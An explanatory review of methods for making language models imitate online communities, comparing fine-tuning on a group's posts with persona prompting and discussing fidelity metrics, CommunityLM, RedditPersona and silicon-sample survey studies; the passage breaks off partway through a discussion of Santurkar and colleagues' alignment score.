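# Making a language model speak for a community: fine-tuning on the group's text or prompting a general model

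## The two routes, and what it means to be faithful to a group

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can write and answer as members of a particular group would, such as the users of a forum, the supporters of a party, or people with the same illness. There are two ways to make it do this. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on text that members of the group have written, and the result is called a community language model. Persona prompting leaves the model unchanged and instructs it to answer as a member of the group. Researchers have tried both for several years and still disagree about how faithfully the models imitate groups, partly because they define faithfulness differently.

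People want these copies for several reasons, one of which is that some groups are hard to survey. Chu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, studied Twitter communities that promote anorexia. They judged it impractical and possibly unethical to screen members with a questionnaire, so they fine-tuned a model on the communities' tweets and gave the questionnaire to the model. They also had moderation in mind. Such models may interest moderators because setting norms is a major part of their work, as Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, and norms differ between communities. Market researchers and pollsters want respondents who cost almost nothing. Qualtrics and a newer firm, Synthetic Users, already sell them, according to Mother Jones' *Polling has an AI respondent problem*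 (2026), and Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, described the prospect of political campaigns running focus groups of simulated voters. Other copies are partisan products, such as Arya, the chatbot of the conservative social network Gab.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Developers build a model in stages, starting with pre-training. In this stage they run an enormous body of text through the model and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it is good at predicting how a passage continues. For each passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To generate text, the program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats the process.

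A model with only this training is a base model. Given the first half of a forum thread, it will produce a plausible second half. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that doing this well requires simulating the people in the thread, including their goals, personalities and writing styles. But a base model makes an awkward assistant, because it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Both patterns occur in its training text.

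The familiar chatbots are instruction-tuned models, which means their developers trained a base model further to do what users ask. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) distinguishes instruction tuning from preference tuning, which rewards output that people like better. Off-the-shelf models commonly have both, along with training to be polite and to refuse harmful requests. Marks and colleagues call all of this later training post-training, and describe its outcome as one character, the Assistant, refined from the many characters a base model can simulate.

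That single character may be a problem for anyone who wants to imitate a community. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three open models before and after post-training on two tasks, using 59 questions about the economy from a survey of Americans. In emulation, the model gave interviews as one respondent at a time, and a second model sorted its free-text answers into the survey's options. In estimation, the model stated what share of a group would choose each option. The base models were better at emulation for every model and group tested, while the post-trained models were generally better at estimation. The post-trained models' interviews were also 8 to 14 times as similar to one another, measured by pairs of adjacent words. In emulation, the post-trained models roughly doubled the real differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans, while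 the base models shrank them to about 70% of their true size.

So an instruction-tuned model can have decent information about a group's opinions and still imitate its members poorly. The base models did consistently better, but not especially well. On the stricter of the two measures, they beat an even split across the options in only 11 of 21 comparisons. We also don't know whether the pattern holds for the strongest models, because their developers do not release the base versions. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a larger test, ran 45 models on 20 sets of human survey and experimental data. It found that instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where people mostly agree but worsened them where people are divided.

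### Changing the weights or changing the prompt

Fine-tuning has a precise objective. Call the community's collected texts D, a single text s, its tokens s₁, s₂ and so on, and the model's weights θ. Starting from the finished model, training adjusts θ to make this sum as small as possible:

L(θ) = − Σ (over texts s in D) Σ (over positions i) log₂ P(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁ ; θ)

P is the probability the model gave to the token a member wrote, given everything before it in the text. Lower probabilities add more to the sum, so a token given a probability of one half adds 1 bit and a token given one in a hundred adds 6.6 bits. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses the same quantity averaged over tokens and texts, which only changes how much long texts count relative to short ones.

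With unlimited text, the sum per token would be lowest when the model's probabilities matched how often members write each continuation. This gives some reason to hope that fine-tuning will preserve a group's variety, since the objective rewards matching the whole range and heavily penalises a model for ruling out something that members do write. But the frequencies come from posts, so members count in proportion to how often they post, and those who only read are left out.

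Fine-tuning can train only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, while the original model stays fixed. Adapters are usually made with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). *RedditPersona* (Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues, 2026) trained LoRA adapters for a model of 3 billion weights on Reddit threads, which is far less work than retraining the model itself. Jiang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CommunityLM on partisan tweets, and GPT-4chan was fine-tuned on posts from the forum 4chan.

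In persona prompting θ never changes. The program samples from

P(answer | persona, question ; θ)

where the bar means "given". The persona can be one line, such as "You are a Russian war blogger", which begins one of the prompts that Gerard, Chang and Volkova (2025), in *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty*, used, or it can be a long profile of an individual. Either way the instruction adds no training. It shifts the probabilities towards things the model already associates with such a person, and some of those associations come from people outside the group. The Cornell researcher Angelina Wang told Mother Jones that simulated respondents represent marginalised groups as outsiders see them. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) raises a similar doubt, that a persona prompt may activate surface features of a group without capturing its diversity.

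In-context examples sit between the two routes. The prompt contains real posts from the community, and the program samples from P(answer | post 1, …, post k, question ; θ). As in fine-tuning, the model gets evidence from the community's members, but its weights stay frozen and it has that evidence only while the posts are in the prompt. Chu and colleagues used this method as their baseline, putting 250 tweets in each prompt and cutting each tweet to 20 tokens. Ghosh and colleagues compare fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and in-context examples to an open-book one.

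The evidence is mixed on whether putting a group's text in the prompt is just a weaker form of fine-tuning on it. Ghosh and colleagues taught 18 models artificial languages by fine-tuning and by prompting, using identical examples. Fine-tuning usually did better on new strings from the same language, and the two methods did equally well on strings from a different one. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found that in-context learning can generalise more flexibly than fine-tuning when both get the same data. Neither experiment used text from a real community, which carries opinions and manners as well as patterns, so they are weak evidence about forums. Builders can also combine the methods, as Ghaffari and colleagues did by naming the community in the prompt while they trained the adapter.

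### Four things a copy can match

Fidelity is how closely a model's output matches the real group on a stated measure. The measure has to be stated because a model can match a group's usual opinion, the spread of opinion within it, its voice, or what it approves and punishes, and matching one does not guarantee matching another.

The usual opinion is the answer that most members give, or the average of their answers, and it is the easiest target. James Bisbee, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, told Mother Jones that simulated survey data can get the average views of Democrats and Republicans right while missing the full range within each party. That range is the spread of opinion, and a model flattens it by portraying the group as more uniform than it is. Flattening hardly matters to a campaign that wants to know which of two slogans its supporters prefer, but it does matter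 to a health researcher looking for the few members of a forum who hold a dangerous belief.

Voice covers vocabulary, tone, length, emotion and hostility. A model could state a rough message board's views correctly but in three courteous paragraphs that nobody on the board would have written. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) compared generated replies with real ones from X, Bluesky and Reddit. The level of toxicity was among the features that distinguished them on all three platforms, as were hashtags and emoji on X.

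What a group approves or punishes is harder to see in its text. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) separates descriptive norms, what most people do, from injunctive norms, what most people approve or disapprove of. The two are easy to confuse because people often do what they approve of. In one of the paper's experiments, drivers returning to a hospital car park found a handbill under the windscreen wiper. When the car park was littered, 41% dropped the handbill on the ground, compared with 11% when it was clean. Among drivers who had just watched a stranger drop a handbill, the gap widened to 54% against 6%. The experiment changed the evidence of what other people do and how much attention drivers paid to it, while society's disapproval of littering stayed the same.

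A collection of posts is evidence of the same sort. It records what members write, including the insults that other members voted down, and a model trained on the posts alone learns the insults without learning how the group received them. To learn the injunctive norm, a builder needs some record of that reception, such as votes or moderators' removals. Goyal and colleagues treated upvotes as a sign of approval and extracted values from 16,000 highly upvoted comments across 80 Reddit communities. *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, a 2026 study of online health communities, took 50 posts whose replies had drawn very different scores and tried to infer the unwritten rule behind each difference. Scores are a rough guide, however. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) notes that a net score of 5 can mean ten upvotes and five downvotes, or 100 upvotes and 95 downvotes.

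### Measuring the match

The most direct test is to ask the model and the group the same survey questions and compare the percentages. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), simulated respondents with extended personal profiles, run on Claude Opus 4.6, missed the results of three real surveys by an average of 12 percentage points. The error was 15 points for Black adults and 16 for Republicans and people who lean Republican. This test needs a real survey to compare against, which researchers lack for a hard-to-reach group.

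A standard political quiz is an easy substitute, and it can at least show when a product does not match its label. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* placed Gab's Arya at the far right of one such quiz, but Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's network Truth Social, came out on the left. Arya also changed its answer between repetitions on 42.5% of the questions, which a single quiz score does not show.

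When the whole spread matters, researchers compute a distance between two distributions of answers. Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to move for the two to match. Wasserstein distance also counts how far they would have to move along an ordered scale, so mistaking "agree" for "strongly agree" adds less to the distance than mistaking it for "strongly disagree". Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far each distribution lies from the average of the two. Measured in bits, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

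Measuring voice requires other tools, such as a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, which can be used to identify the community a generated post imitates. Chu and colleagues trained theirs on real tweets and then ran it on generated ones. However, caricatures also score well on this test. Ghaffari and colleagues tried five ways of defining a community, and the adapter whose communities were easiest to tell apart produced the text least like real Reddit comments.

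A different classifier separates human from machine text. An ideal imitation would reduce its accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing. Pagan and colleagues optimised their models' output to sound human, but their classifiers were still right 70% to 80% of the time. Passing this test would show only that a text resembles human writing, and they also found that making replies harder to detect moved their meaning further from what the real user had written.

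Human judges can notice things no classifier was built to find. Chu and colleagues had two specialists in eating disorders compare the harmful content of real and generated tweets. Ordinary readers are less reliable judges, because they routinely overlook the cues that give machine text away, as Pagan and colleagues note, and some do not pay attention. In the first experiment of *When Detection Fails* (2025), 51 participants failed the check questions, leaving 2,212 of 3,640 judgements usable. The remaining participants spotted tweets from an ordinary model more easily than participants in the second experiment spotted tweets from a fine-tuned one.

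A respectable score can hide a serious fault. Suppose a community's answers to a question split 70/20/10 across three options, and the model's split 95/5/0.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Model | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Average of the two | 82.5% | 12.5% | 5% |

The model's most common answer is the same as the community's, so the model gets a perfect score on a test that compares only that answer. To calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence, we multiply each of the community's shares by the base-2 logarithm of its ratio to the average of the community's and model's shares, then add the results: 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.825) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.125) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.05), or about 0.070 bits. The same sum for the model is 0.127 bits. The divergence is the mean of the two sums, about 0.10 bits.

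That distance looks small on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the copy leaves out the views of one member in ten and shrinks the community's second opinion to a quarter of its real size. In the experiments of Gerard and colleagues, models with no community alignment, or aligned to the opposing community, were between 0.30 and 0.44 from the real group. The total variation distance between the copy and the community is 0.25, which means that a quarter of all the answers are in the wrong place.

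The divergence also doesn't show which way a model errs. A model that split its answers 34/38/28 would also score 0.10 bits, but it would err in the opposite direction, nearly tripling the smallest minority's share and getting the most common answer wrong. Anyone judging a community model should therefore ask for the percentages behind the score.

Real models make larger errors of the first kind. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 98% of the simulated Americans answered that China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries. Only 42% of real Americans gave that answer, while 24% said that both benefit equally, 10% said that the United States benefits more and 19% were unsure. On 47% of the questions, the simulated respondents left at least one answer unchosen, whereas the human respondents chose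 every answer at least once on every question.

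## Fine-tuning a model on a community's own posts

To fine-tune a model on a community's posts, a builder decides who belongs to the community, collects and cleans their posts, chooses a starting model and a data format, then trains and tests the model. *CommunityLM* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2022) is a good example because it describes nearly all of these steps. The researchers trained one copy of a model on tweets by Democrats and another on tweets by Republicans, then checked whether the attitudes to politicians and social groups in the two copies' output matched those in a real survey.

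CommunityLM used the smallest version of GPT-2, a base model from 2019 that is now outdated. It has 124 million weights, whereas most of the newer experiments in this section used models with 3 to 8 billion. But researchers still consider the method usable. In *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government*, EBanks and Jain (2026) suggest training similar models for individual states, metropolitan areas and congressional districts.

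### Deciding who belongs

Jiang and colleagues inferred Twitter users' politics from the politicians they followed. They started with about 1.07 million active users in the United States and a list of 473 Democratic and 457 Republican politicians. A user counted as a Democrat after following at least six of the Democrats and none of the Republicans, and as a Republican after following at least two of the Republicans and none of the Democrats. They chose these thresholds so that the sizes of the groups would roughly match a Pew estimate of the parties' shares of Twitter users. This left 182,788 Democrats and 72,186 Republicans.

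That is less than a quarter of the users they started with. They excluded anyone who followed politicians from both parties or who followed too few politicians. The two models therefore imitate committed partisans who use Twitter to keep up with their own side's politicians, and these people may differ a good deal from the party's voters.

Researchers have also identified groups in other ways. OpinionGPT, which *Beyond Marginal Distributions* evaluated, has a separate adapter for each of several demographic groups, trained on Reddit forums with names of the form "AskX". Chu and colleagues looked for clusters of people who retweeted one another. In *BluePrint* (2025), a dataset from the social network Bluesky, the groups are clusters of users who behave alike.

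Ghaffari and colleagues tested how much the definition of a community matters by changing it while keeping the data the same. For their framework, RedditPersona, they collected 16 million comments from 112 subreddits (Reddit's forums) on topics related to urban well-being. They sorted about 300,000 users in five ways: by the subreddit where each user was most active, by overlap in the subreddits they used, by the similarity of what they wrote, by a mixture of overlap and similarity, and by who replied to whom. For each grouping, they trained one adapter on the ten largest communities and generated replies to Reddit threads left out of the training data.

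| How users are grouped | Agreement with subreddits | Identifiable as the community | Resemblance to real text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-used subreddit | (reference) | 0.262 | 0.079 |
| Overlap in subreddits | 0.586 | 0.239 | 0.105 |
| Overlap and similar text | 0.522 | 0.224 | 0.157 |
| Replies to one another | 0.327 | 0.167 | 0.164 |
| Similar text | 0.319 | 0.132 | 0.205 |

The first column measures how closely each grouping agrees with the division into subreddits, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. The second is the score of a classifier that predicted which of the ten communities a generated reply was imitating, where guessing would score about 0.1. The third is MAUVE, which measures how closely a body of generated text matches a body of real text, with higher scores for a closer match. The more a grouping agreed with the subreddits, the easier its communities were to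 identify and the less the generated text resembled real comments.

Ghaffari and colleagues do not explain this trade-off. It may arise because subreddits differ mainly in subject, so the classifier could sort many of the replies by topic. If so, the first row overstates how well the adapter learned each forum's style, though even in that row the classifier was usually wrong. Dividing people into communities may also reduce resemblance. An adapter trained on everyone together scored 0.239 for resemblance, higher than any of the five, but that score is based on only 200 generated replies, compared with 2,000 for each of the others. The unmodified model scored 0.025.

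RedditPersona combines fine-tuning and prompting by training one adapter for ten communities and naming the one to imitate in the prompt. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference between two imitated communities comes from the adapter's weights and how much from the name in the prompt.

### Collecting and cleaning the posts

Jiang and colleagues used tweets from 1 January 2019 to 10 April 2020. They stopped there because the survey they planned to compare against began that day, and later tweets might have given the models information that the respondents lacked. They replaced usernames with a placeholder, deleted links and removed every tweet of fewer than ten tokens. This left 7.55 million Democratic tweets and 4,759,441 Republican ones. They then discarded Democratic tweets at random until the two sets were the same size, because otherwise one model might have done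 better simply from having more training data.

Rules for cleaning the posts change the voice that the model learns. A minimum length of ten tokens removes the one-line jeers and jokes that make up much of Twitter. Chu and colleagues removed hashtags and emoji, which are part of how people write on Twitter. Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, dropped every exchange that contained a link or an image, because their models could read only text.

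Some builders remove text for ethical reasons. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran a hate-speech classifier over their left-wing and right-wing training text and deleted whatever it flagged, to avoid creating hateful models. The precaution is sensible, but it means the models learned from text that was politer than what each community actually writes.

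### Choosing the starting model and the format

GPT-2 is a base model, so Jiang and colleagues gave it the beginning of a tweet to complete instead of asking it a question. An instruction-tuned model would have answered questions, but in the style of an assistant.

The evidence mostly favours base models for imitating social media posts. Pagan and colleagues found that the base versions of Llama, Mistral and Apertus were the hardest of their nine models to tell from people. They tried fine-tuning last, after adding a persona, sample replies and relevant earlier posts to the prompt. Fine-tuning helped the instruction-tuned models most and made some of the base models easier to detect.

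*The Silicon Society Cookbook* (Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues, 2026) reports fine-tuning four models on Bluesky data, with 25 adapters for each, and scoring them on SimBench, where a higher score means a closer match to human answers. Qwen, the only instruction-tuned model of the four, improved from −34.9 to −26.9 on average. An ordinary Llama base model scored −0.1 before fine-tuning and 1.1 afterwards. The choice of starting model made far more difference than the fine-tuning did. However, starting from a base model does not guarantee natural text. A classifier recognised threads from the fine-tuned Gemma base model 99.5% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the fine-tuned Qwen.

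Fine-tuning an instruction-tuned model only on posts can also weaken its ability to follow instructions. BluePrint therefore mixed general instruction-and-answer examples into its training data, and Chu and colleagues did the same.

The format of the training data determines what the model learns to do. CommunityLM was trained on raw posts, so it learned to write tweets from scratch. Schwager and colleagues paired each post with the message it answered, so their models learned how users react. A third option is to have a stronger model distil the posts into questions and answers, as *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT* (2024) did with GPT-4o.

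When the posts are replies, the builder must also decide which tokens count towards the training objective. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) counted only the user's final reply. Schwager and colleagues counted the whole sequence, including the messages that the users were answering. Those messages often come from outsiders, such as a newspaper or a political opponent, so a model trained this way learns to produce both the outsiders' text and the members' replies.

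### Adapters, full training and the number of epochs

The alternative to an adapter is full training, which can change every weight in the model. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, give the formula for LoRA. If W₀ is one of the model's tables of weights, with d rows and k columns, LoRA leaves it unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

W = W₀ + α · BA

B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α controls the strength of the addition. Training adjusts only A and B, which together contain r × (d + k) numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table with r set to 16, the value Ghaffari and colleagues used, that is about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1%.

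*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reviews evidence that LoRA adapters leave a model's predictions closer to those of the original, while full training fits the new data more closely. Staying close to the original can preserve general knowledge that the builder of a community model wants to keep, but also habits of style that members of the community don't share. The review also notes that LoRA is more sensitive than full training to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.

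Models trained with adapters seem to copy less of their training text. Wang and Li trained several sizes of GPT-2, including the 124-million-weight version used in CommunityLM, for ten epochs (full passes through the training text), though on scientific papers instead of tweets. They then ran a plagiarism detector on 1,000 samples from each model. When all the weights were trained, copying increased with model size and with the number of times each paper appeared in the data. The rate of close paraphrase passed 50% when each paper appeared 20 times. With LoRA, the detector found almost no copying, whatever the model size or number of repeats.

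An adapter can still memorise its training data if it is trained for long enough. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports substantial memorisation in LoRA models after 20 epochs.

Researchers differ widely on the number of epochs. Schwager and colleagues and Ghaffari and colleagues used one, and Chu and colleagues used three. Jiang and colleagues used ten, reasoning that GPT-2 had not been built for tweets and that its loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) kept falling throughout. A falling loss is weak evidence of general learning if it is measured on the training text, because it also falls when a model memorises that text. The usual safeguard is to set some posts aside and stop training when the loss on those posts stops improving.

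Fine-tuning also improves form more than content in some languages. When Schwager and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 8 billion weights on English replies, the output moved closer to the real replies in both wording and meaning. In German, the wording improved but the meaning barely changed. In Luxembourgish, which the models knew poorly, the replies became much closer to the right length but their meaning moved further from what users had written, so a builder who checked only style might think the training had worked. One model's Luxembourgish replies went from nearly three times as long as the real ones to within 8% of the right length.

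### Testing CommunityLM against a survey

Jiang and colleagues tested their two models with the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters. In April 2020, ANES researchers asked 3,080 adults to rate 16 people and 14 groups from 0 to 100. The people included Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Anthony Fauci, and the groups included feminists, labour unions and big business.

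For each of these 30 items, they gave both models an opening such as "Joe Biden is the" and generated 1,000 completions. A second program classified the sentiment of each completion as positive (1), neutral (0) or negative (−1), and they used the average as the model's attitude to the item. If the Democratic model had the higher average, they predicted that Democrats liked the item more. The prediction was correct if Democrats had also given the item the higher average rating in the survey.

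They also ran simpler methods for comparison. In a keyword search, they found real tweets that mentioned a person's surname or a group and averaged their sentiment in the same way. In persona prompting, they put "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think" before each opening and gave it to GPT-2 and Curie, a version of the larger GPT-3, without training either model further.

| Method, with its best wording | Accuracy | Items right out of 30 |
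|---|---|---|
| CommunityLM, fine-tuned from GPT-2 | 97.33% | 29.2 |
| GPT-3 Curie, prompted | 93.33% | 28 |
| Keyword search by surname | 93.33% | 28 |
| CommunityLM, trained from scratch | 90.67% | 27.2 |
| GPT-2, prompted | 77.33% | 23.2 |
| Always answering "Democrats" | 70% | 21 |

The GPT-2 scores include fractions because they are averages of five runs. CommunityLM leads both the keyword search and the prompted GPT-3 by about one item. Some later accounts make this lead look larger, such as EBanks and Jain's, which compares CommunityLM's 97.29 on a related measure, the weighted F1 score, with 84.02 for GPT-3. GPT-3 scored 84.02 with one particular prompt wording and 93.50 with its best, which reduces the gap from 13 points to less than 4.

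Small changes in the procedure could also shift the score by more than CommunityLM's lead. CommunityLM scored 97.33% with the opening "X is the", 91.33% with "X is a" and 84.67% with the name alone. GPT-3 was just as sensitive and did best with "X is". When Jiang and colleagues replaced their sentiment classifier with a simpler one based on word lists, CommunityLM fell to 93.33%, the same as the keyword search.

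The scoring also doesn't account for how much each party likes something. In the survey, Democrats rated Barack Obama at 81 and Republicans at 30, while their ratings for White people were 71 and 77. Each counts as one item, and a model gets full credit for predicting which party gives the higher rating, by any margin. The item CommunityLM missed was White people.

Both CommunityLM models rated Andrew Yang, a candidate for the Democratic nomination in 2020, highly. The keyword search ranked him first of the 16 people among Democrats and third among Republicans, but the survey ranked him eleventh and eighth. The prediction still counted as correct because Democrats did like him more than Republicans did. The keyword search used real tweets, so the error was already in the data, and Jiang and colleagues attributed it to the sort of people who use Twitter. The models may have reproduced the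 views of partisan Twitter users more accurately than those of Democrats and Republicans in general.

Jiang and colleagues checked the completions for the best prompt wording and found that 64.93% of the Republican model's and 69.56% of the Democratic model's already appeared in the training tweets, ignoring capitalization. For most of its answers, then, each model was working much like a search engine for tweets that begin with a given phrase. This does not invalidate the sentiment scores, since real tweets are good evidence of what members think, but it makes the test a poor guide to how the model would do on a subject the community had never discussed.

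Some signs suggest that CommunityLM learned more than the tweets themselves. "Hispanic people" occurs only 28 times in the Democratic tweets and 21 times in the Republican ones, and "labor unions" 68 and 27 times, yet the model got both right. A keyword search restricted to full names got only 26 items right, so the model apparently learned to connect different names for the same person.

Jiang and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how they generated the completions. In one place they say they used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and in another they describe random sampling. Sampling seems more likely, because greedy decoding would have produced the same completion 1,000 times. Each model would then have produced only 30 different outputs, and no whole number out of 30 gives 64.93%. The difference matters to anyone who wants to repeat the experiment,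 since Jiang and colleagues recommend moving away from greedy decoding, and using fewer epochs, to reduce copying.

Jiang and colleagues also tried training a single model on both parties' tweets together and then telling it which party to speak for. Its accuracy was between 38% and 55%, below the 70% that comes from always answering "Democrats" and worse than GPT-2 with no extra training. They suspect that the two sides' opinions cancelled out. Another likely reason is that the training data didn't mark which party a tweet came from, so the model had little basis for connecting the words "As a Republican" with what Republicans wrote. In RedditPersona, by contrast, every training example came with the name of its community.

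### How far training moves a model's politics

Feng and colleagues took GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, and trained each further on left-wing, centrist and right-wing text from news sites and from Reddit, six collections in all. The Reddit collections held roughly 800,000 to 950,000 texts each. They then gave the models the 62 statements of the political compass test, which produces an economic score and a social score. Both scores run from −10 to 10, with conservative views at the positive end.

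Left-wing text generally moved the models to the left and right-wing text moved them to the right, but most of the shifts were small. The largest shift that Feng and colleagues single out was in RoBERTa, whose social score went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-wing Reddit text. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news changed it by 0.64. They suggest that Reddit had the larger effect because political arguments on social media are more often about cultural issues.

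They also tried to make RoBERTa extreme by training it on more partisan text and for more epochs. Its economic score stayed near the centre, and its social score changed without getting close to either end of the scale. This is limited evidence that quantity alone does not make a model extreme, because they had already removed text that looked hateful and the models were small. They also warn that other people might succeed by other means.

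These results don't necessarily conflict with CommunityLM's. Fine-tuning on thousands of tweets that mention a particular politician can teach a model the community's contempt for that politician, yet hardly change its response to a general statement, such as one about whether land should be for sale. Someone who wants a model to speak for a community on many subjects should therefore test it on many, including ones members rarely discuss.

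The training also affected how well the models recognised hate speech. Feng and colleagues trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, using the same examples for each. The version trained on left-wing Reddit scored 89.8 on hate speech against Black people and 85.1 on hate speech against White people, while the version trained on right-wing Reddit scored 88.0 and 86.9. The differences are small, but they suggest that if moderators build a filter on a community model, it may detect hate speech against some groups less well than a filter built on another model would.

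### Who is missing from the text

Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues grouped users by what they had liked or reposted as well as what they had written, which partly includes members who don't write posts. In BluePrint's training format, a model can respond to a post by liking, reposting or ignoring it, so it can learn from reactions that involve no writing, though neither method includes people who only read.

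Builders often exclude members who post little, because a few posts give little information about a person. Schwager and colleagues left out anyone with fewer than four replies. Ghaffari and colleagues required at least ten comments spread over at least two of the subreddits in their study. That rule also excludes someone who has written hundreds of comments in one forum and none elsewhere, even though that person may be as typical as any other member of the forum.

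Among the people who remain, frequent posters still count for more. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues tried to correct for this by combining 25 adapters, each of which imitates a different type of user. They calculated what share of the simulated population each type should have for the combined answers to match real people's as closely as possible. For one of their starting models, the weighted mixture scored 17.1 on SimBench, compared with 14.6 for the best single adapter. However, they chose the shares using SimBench, so the improvement might be smaller on new questions. The correction also requires answers from real people, and builders often use a community model because they don't have any.

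Moderation also removes posts from the training data. The Luxembourgish comments in the study by Schwager and colleagues came from the website of RTL, a broadcaster whose moderators take down abusive posts, so the models were not trained on those posts. Bans exclude some users altogether. CommunityLM sampled only users who had tweeted both before and after the 2020 election, which ruled out anyone who had left Twitter in between or been banned.

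The training data also leaves out members who join after the collection date and any later change of mind among existing members. Jiang and colleagues note that Fauci was less divisive in early 2020 than he later became. Republicans in the ANES survey still gave him an average rating of 58 out of 100. Jiang and colleagues also assigned users to parties by the politicians those users followed in February 2022, two or three years after the tweets. If someone had changed sides in the meantime, their old tweets would have been assigned to the new party.

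Feng and colleagues divided their training text into periods before and after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. In most cases, the models trained on the later text ended up further from the political centre than those trained on earlier text from the same kinds of sources. A community model reflects the opinions of the period its training posts come from until someone retrains it on newer posts.

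## Prompting a general model to speak as a member of a community

A builder who prompts a general model needs no training run and can switch communities by editing a few lines of the prompt. But the result depends on what the model has already learned about the group, and prompts differ mainly in how much they rely on that knowledge.

### From a group's name to its posts

Pew has asked Americans whether a decline in the share of people who belong to an organised religion is good or bad for society. The table shows four ways to put that question to a model meant to answer for r/Christianity, a Reddit forum. The wordings are invented examples.

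| Prompt | What comes before the question | What the model must already have learned |
|---|---|---|
| Group's name | "You are a member of r/Christianity." | What this forum's members think about the subject |
| Demographic description | "I am a 58-year-old woman from Ohio. I am a Republican and go to church every week." | How people with these traits tend to answer |
| Life story | Several pages that begin "I grew up two doors from the church where my father was a deacon" | How a person with this past and this way of talking would see the question |
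| Real posts | A dozen of the forum's comments about empty churches | How to get from what members wrote to an answer they haven't written |

Naming the group in the prompt is enough only if the training text contained plenty about it, so this will fail for a new or private forum. A demographic description also works for obscure communities, but it doesn't single out a forum's members. Most churchgoing Republicans in Ohio, for example, have never posted on r/Christianity. A life story has the same weakness unless the builder knows what sort of people the members are. Prompting with real posts requires the least prior knowledge of the group, though someone has to collect the posts and pick those relevant to the question.

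### Early results with GPT-3

The best-known early evidence for persona prompting comes from Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*. They gave GPT-3, a base model from 2020, first-person descriptions of real survey respondents and called the simulated respondents a silicon sample. The people who wrote GPT-3's training text are not a cross-section of the country, and the method tries to correct for that. If V is a vote and b is a description, the estimate is

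P(V) = Σ (over descriptions b) P(V | b ; θ) × P(b)

A representative survey supplies P(b), how common each description is. The model supplies only P(V | b ; θ), the probability of each vote given a description. The estimate can therefore be right even if the training text overrepresents one kind of person, if the model has learned how each kind votes.

For the main test, Argyle and colleagues described each respondent in the American National Election Studies with up to ten facts, including race, age, church attendance, party and ideology. They then recorded the probability that GPT-3 would finish a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for" with each candidate's name. To compare individuals, they counted a probability above one half for the Republican candidate as a Republican vote.

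| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, survey | Individual votes matched | Matched among pure independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% | 59% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% | 62% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% | 53% |

GPT-3 matched individuals' votes no worse in 2020 than in the other two elections, even though the 2020 election took place after its training text ended. But the descriptions stated each person's party and ideology, which probably explains most of the match. GPT-3 matched 97% of strong partisans in all three years, while for people with no party leaning it did little better than chance.

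Their other two experiments depended less on party. In one, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, and 2,873 people judged whether its lists and real ones were written by humans. They attributed 61.2% of GPT-3's lists and 61.7% of the human lists to humans. In the other, GPT-3 received a respondent's answers to eleven questions and predicted the twelfth. The relationships between answers were about as strong as in the real survey, with an average difference of 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1.

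Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, were much less encouraging. They tried to steer models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs towards 22 American groups on 500 contentious Pew questions. Each prompt named the group in one of three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a line of biography, or as an instruction to pretend. They scored the match between the model's distribution of answers and the group's as

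alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the Wasserstein distance and N is the number of answer options. A perfect match scores 1. For each question they counted whichever of the three prompts came closest to the group's real answers, an advantage that a builder without survey data would not have.

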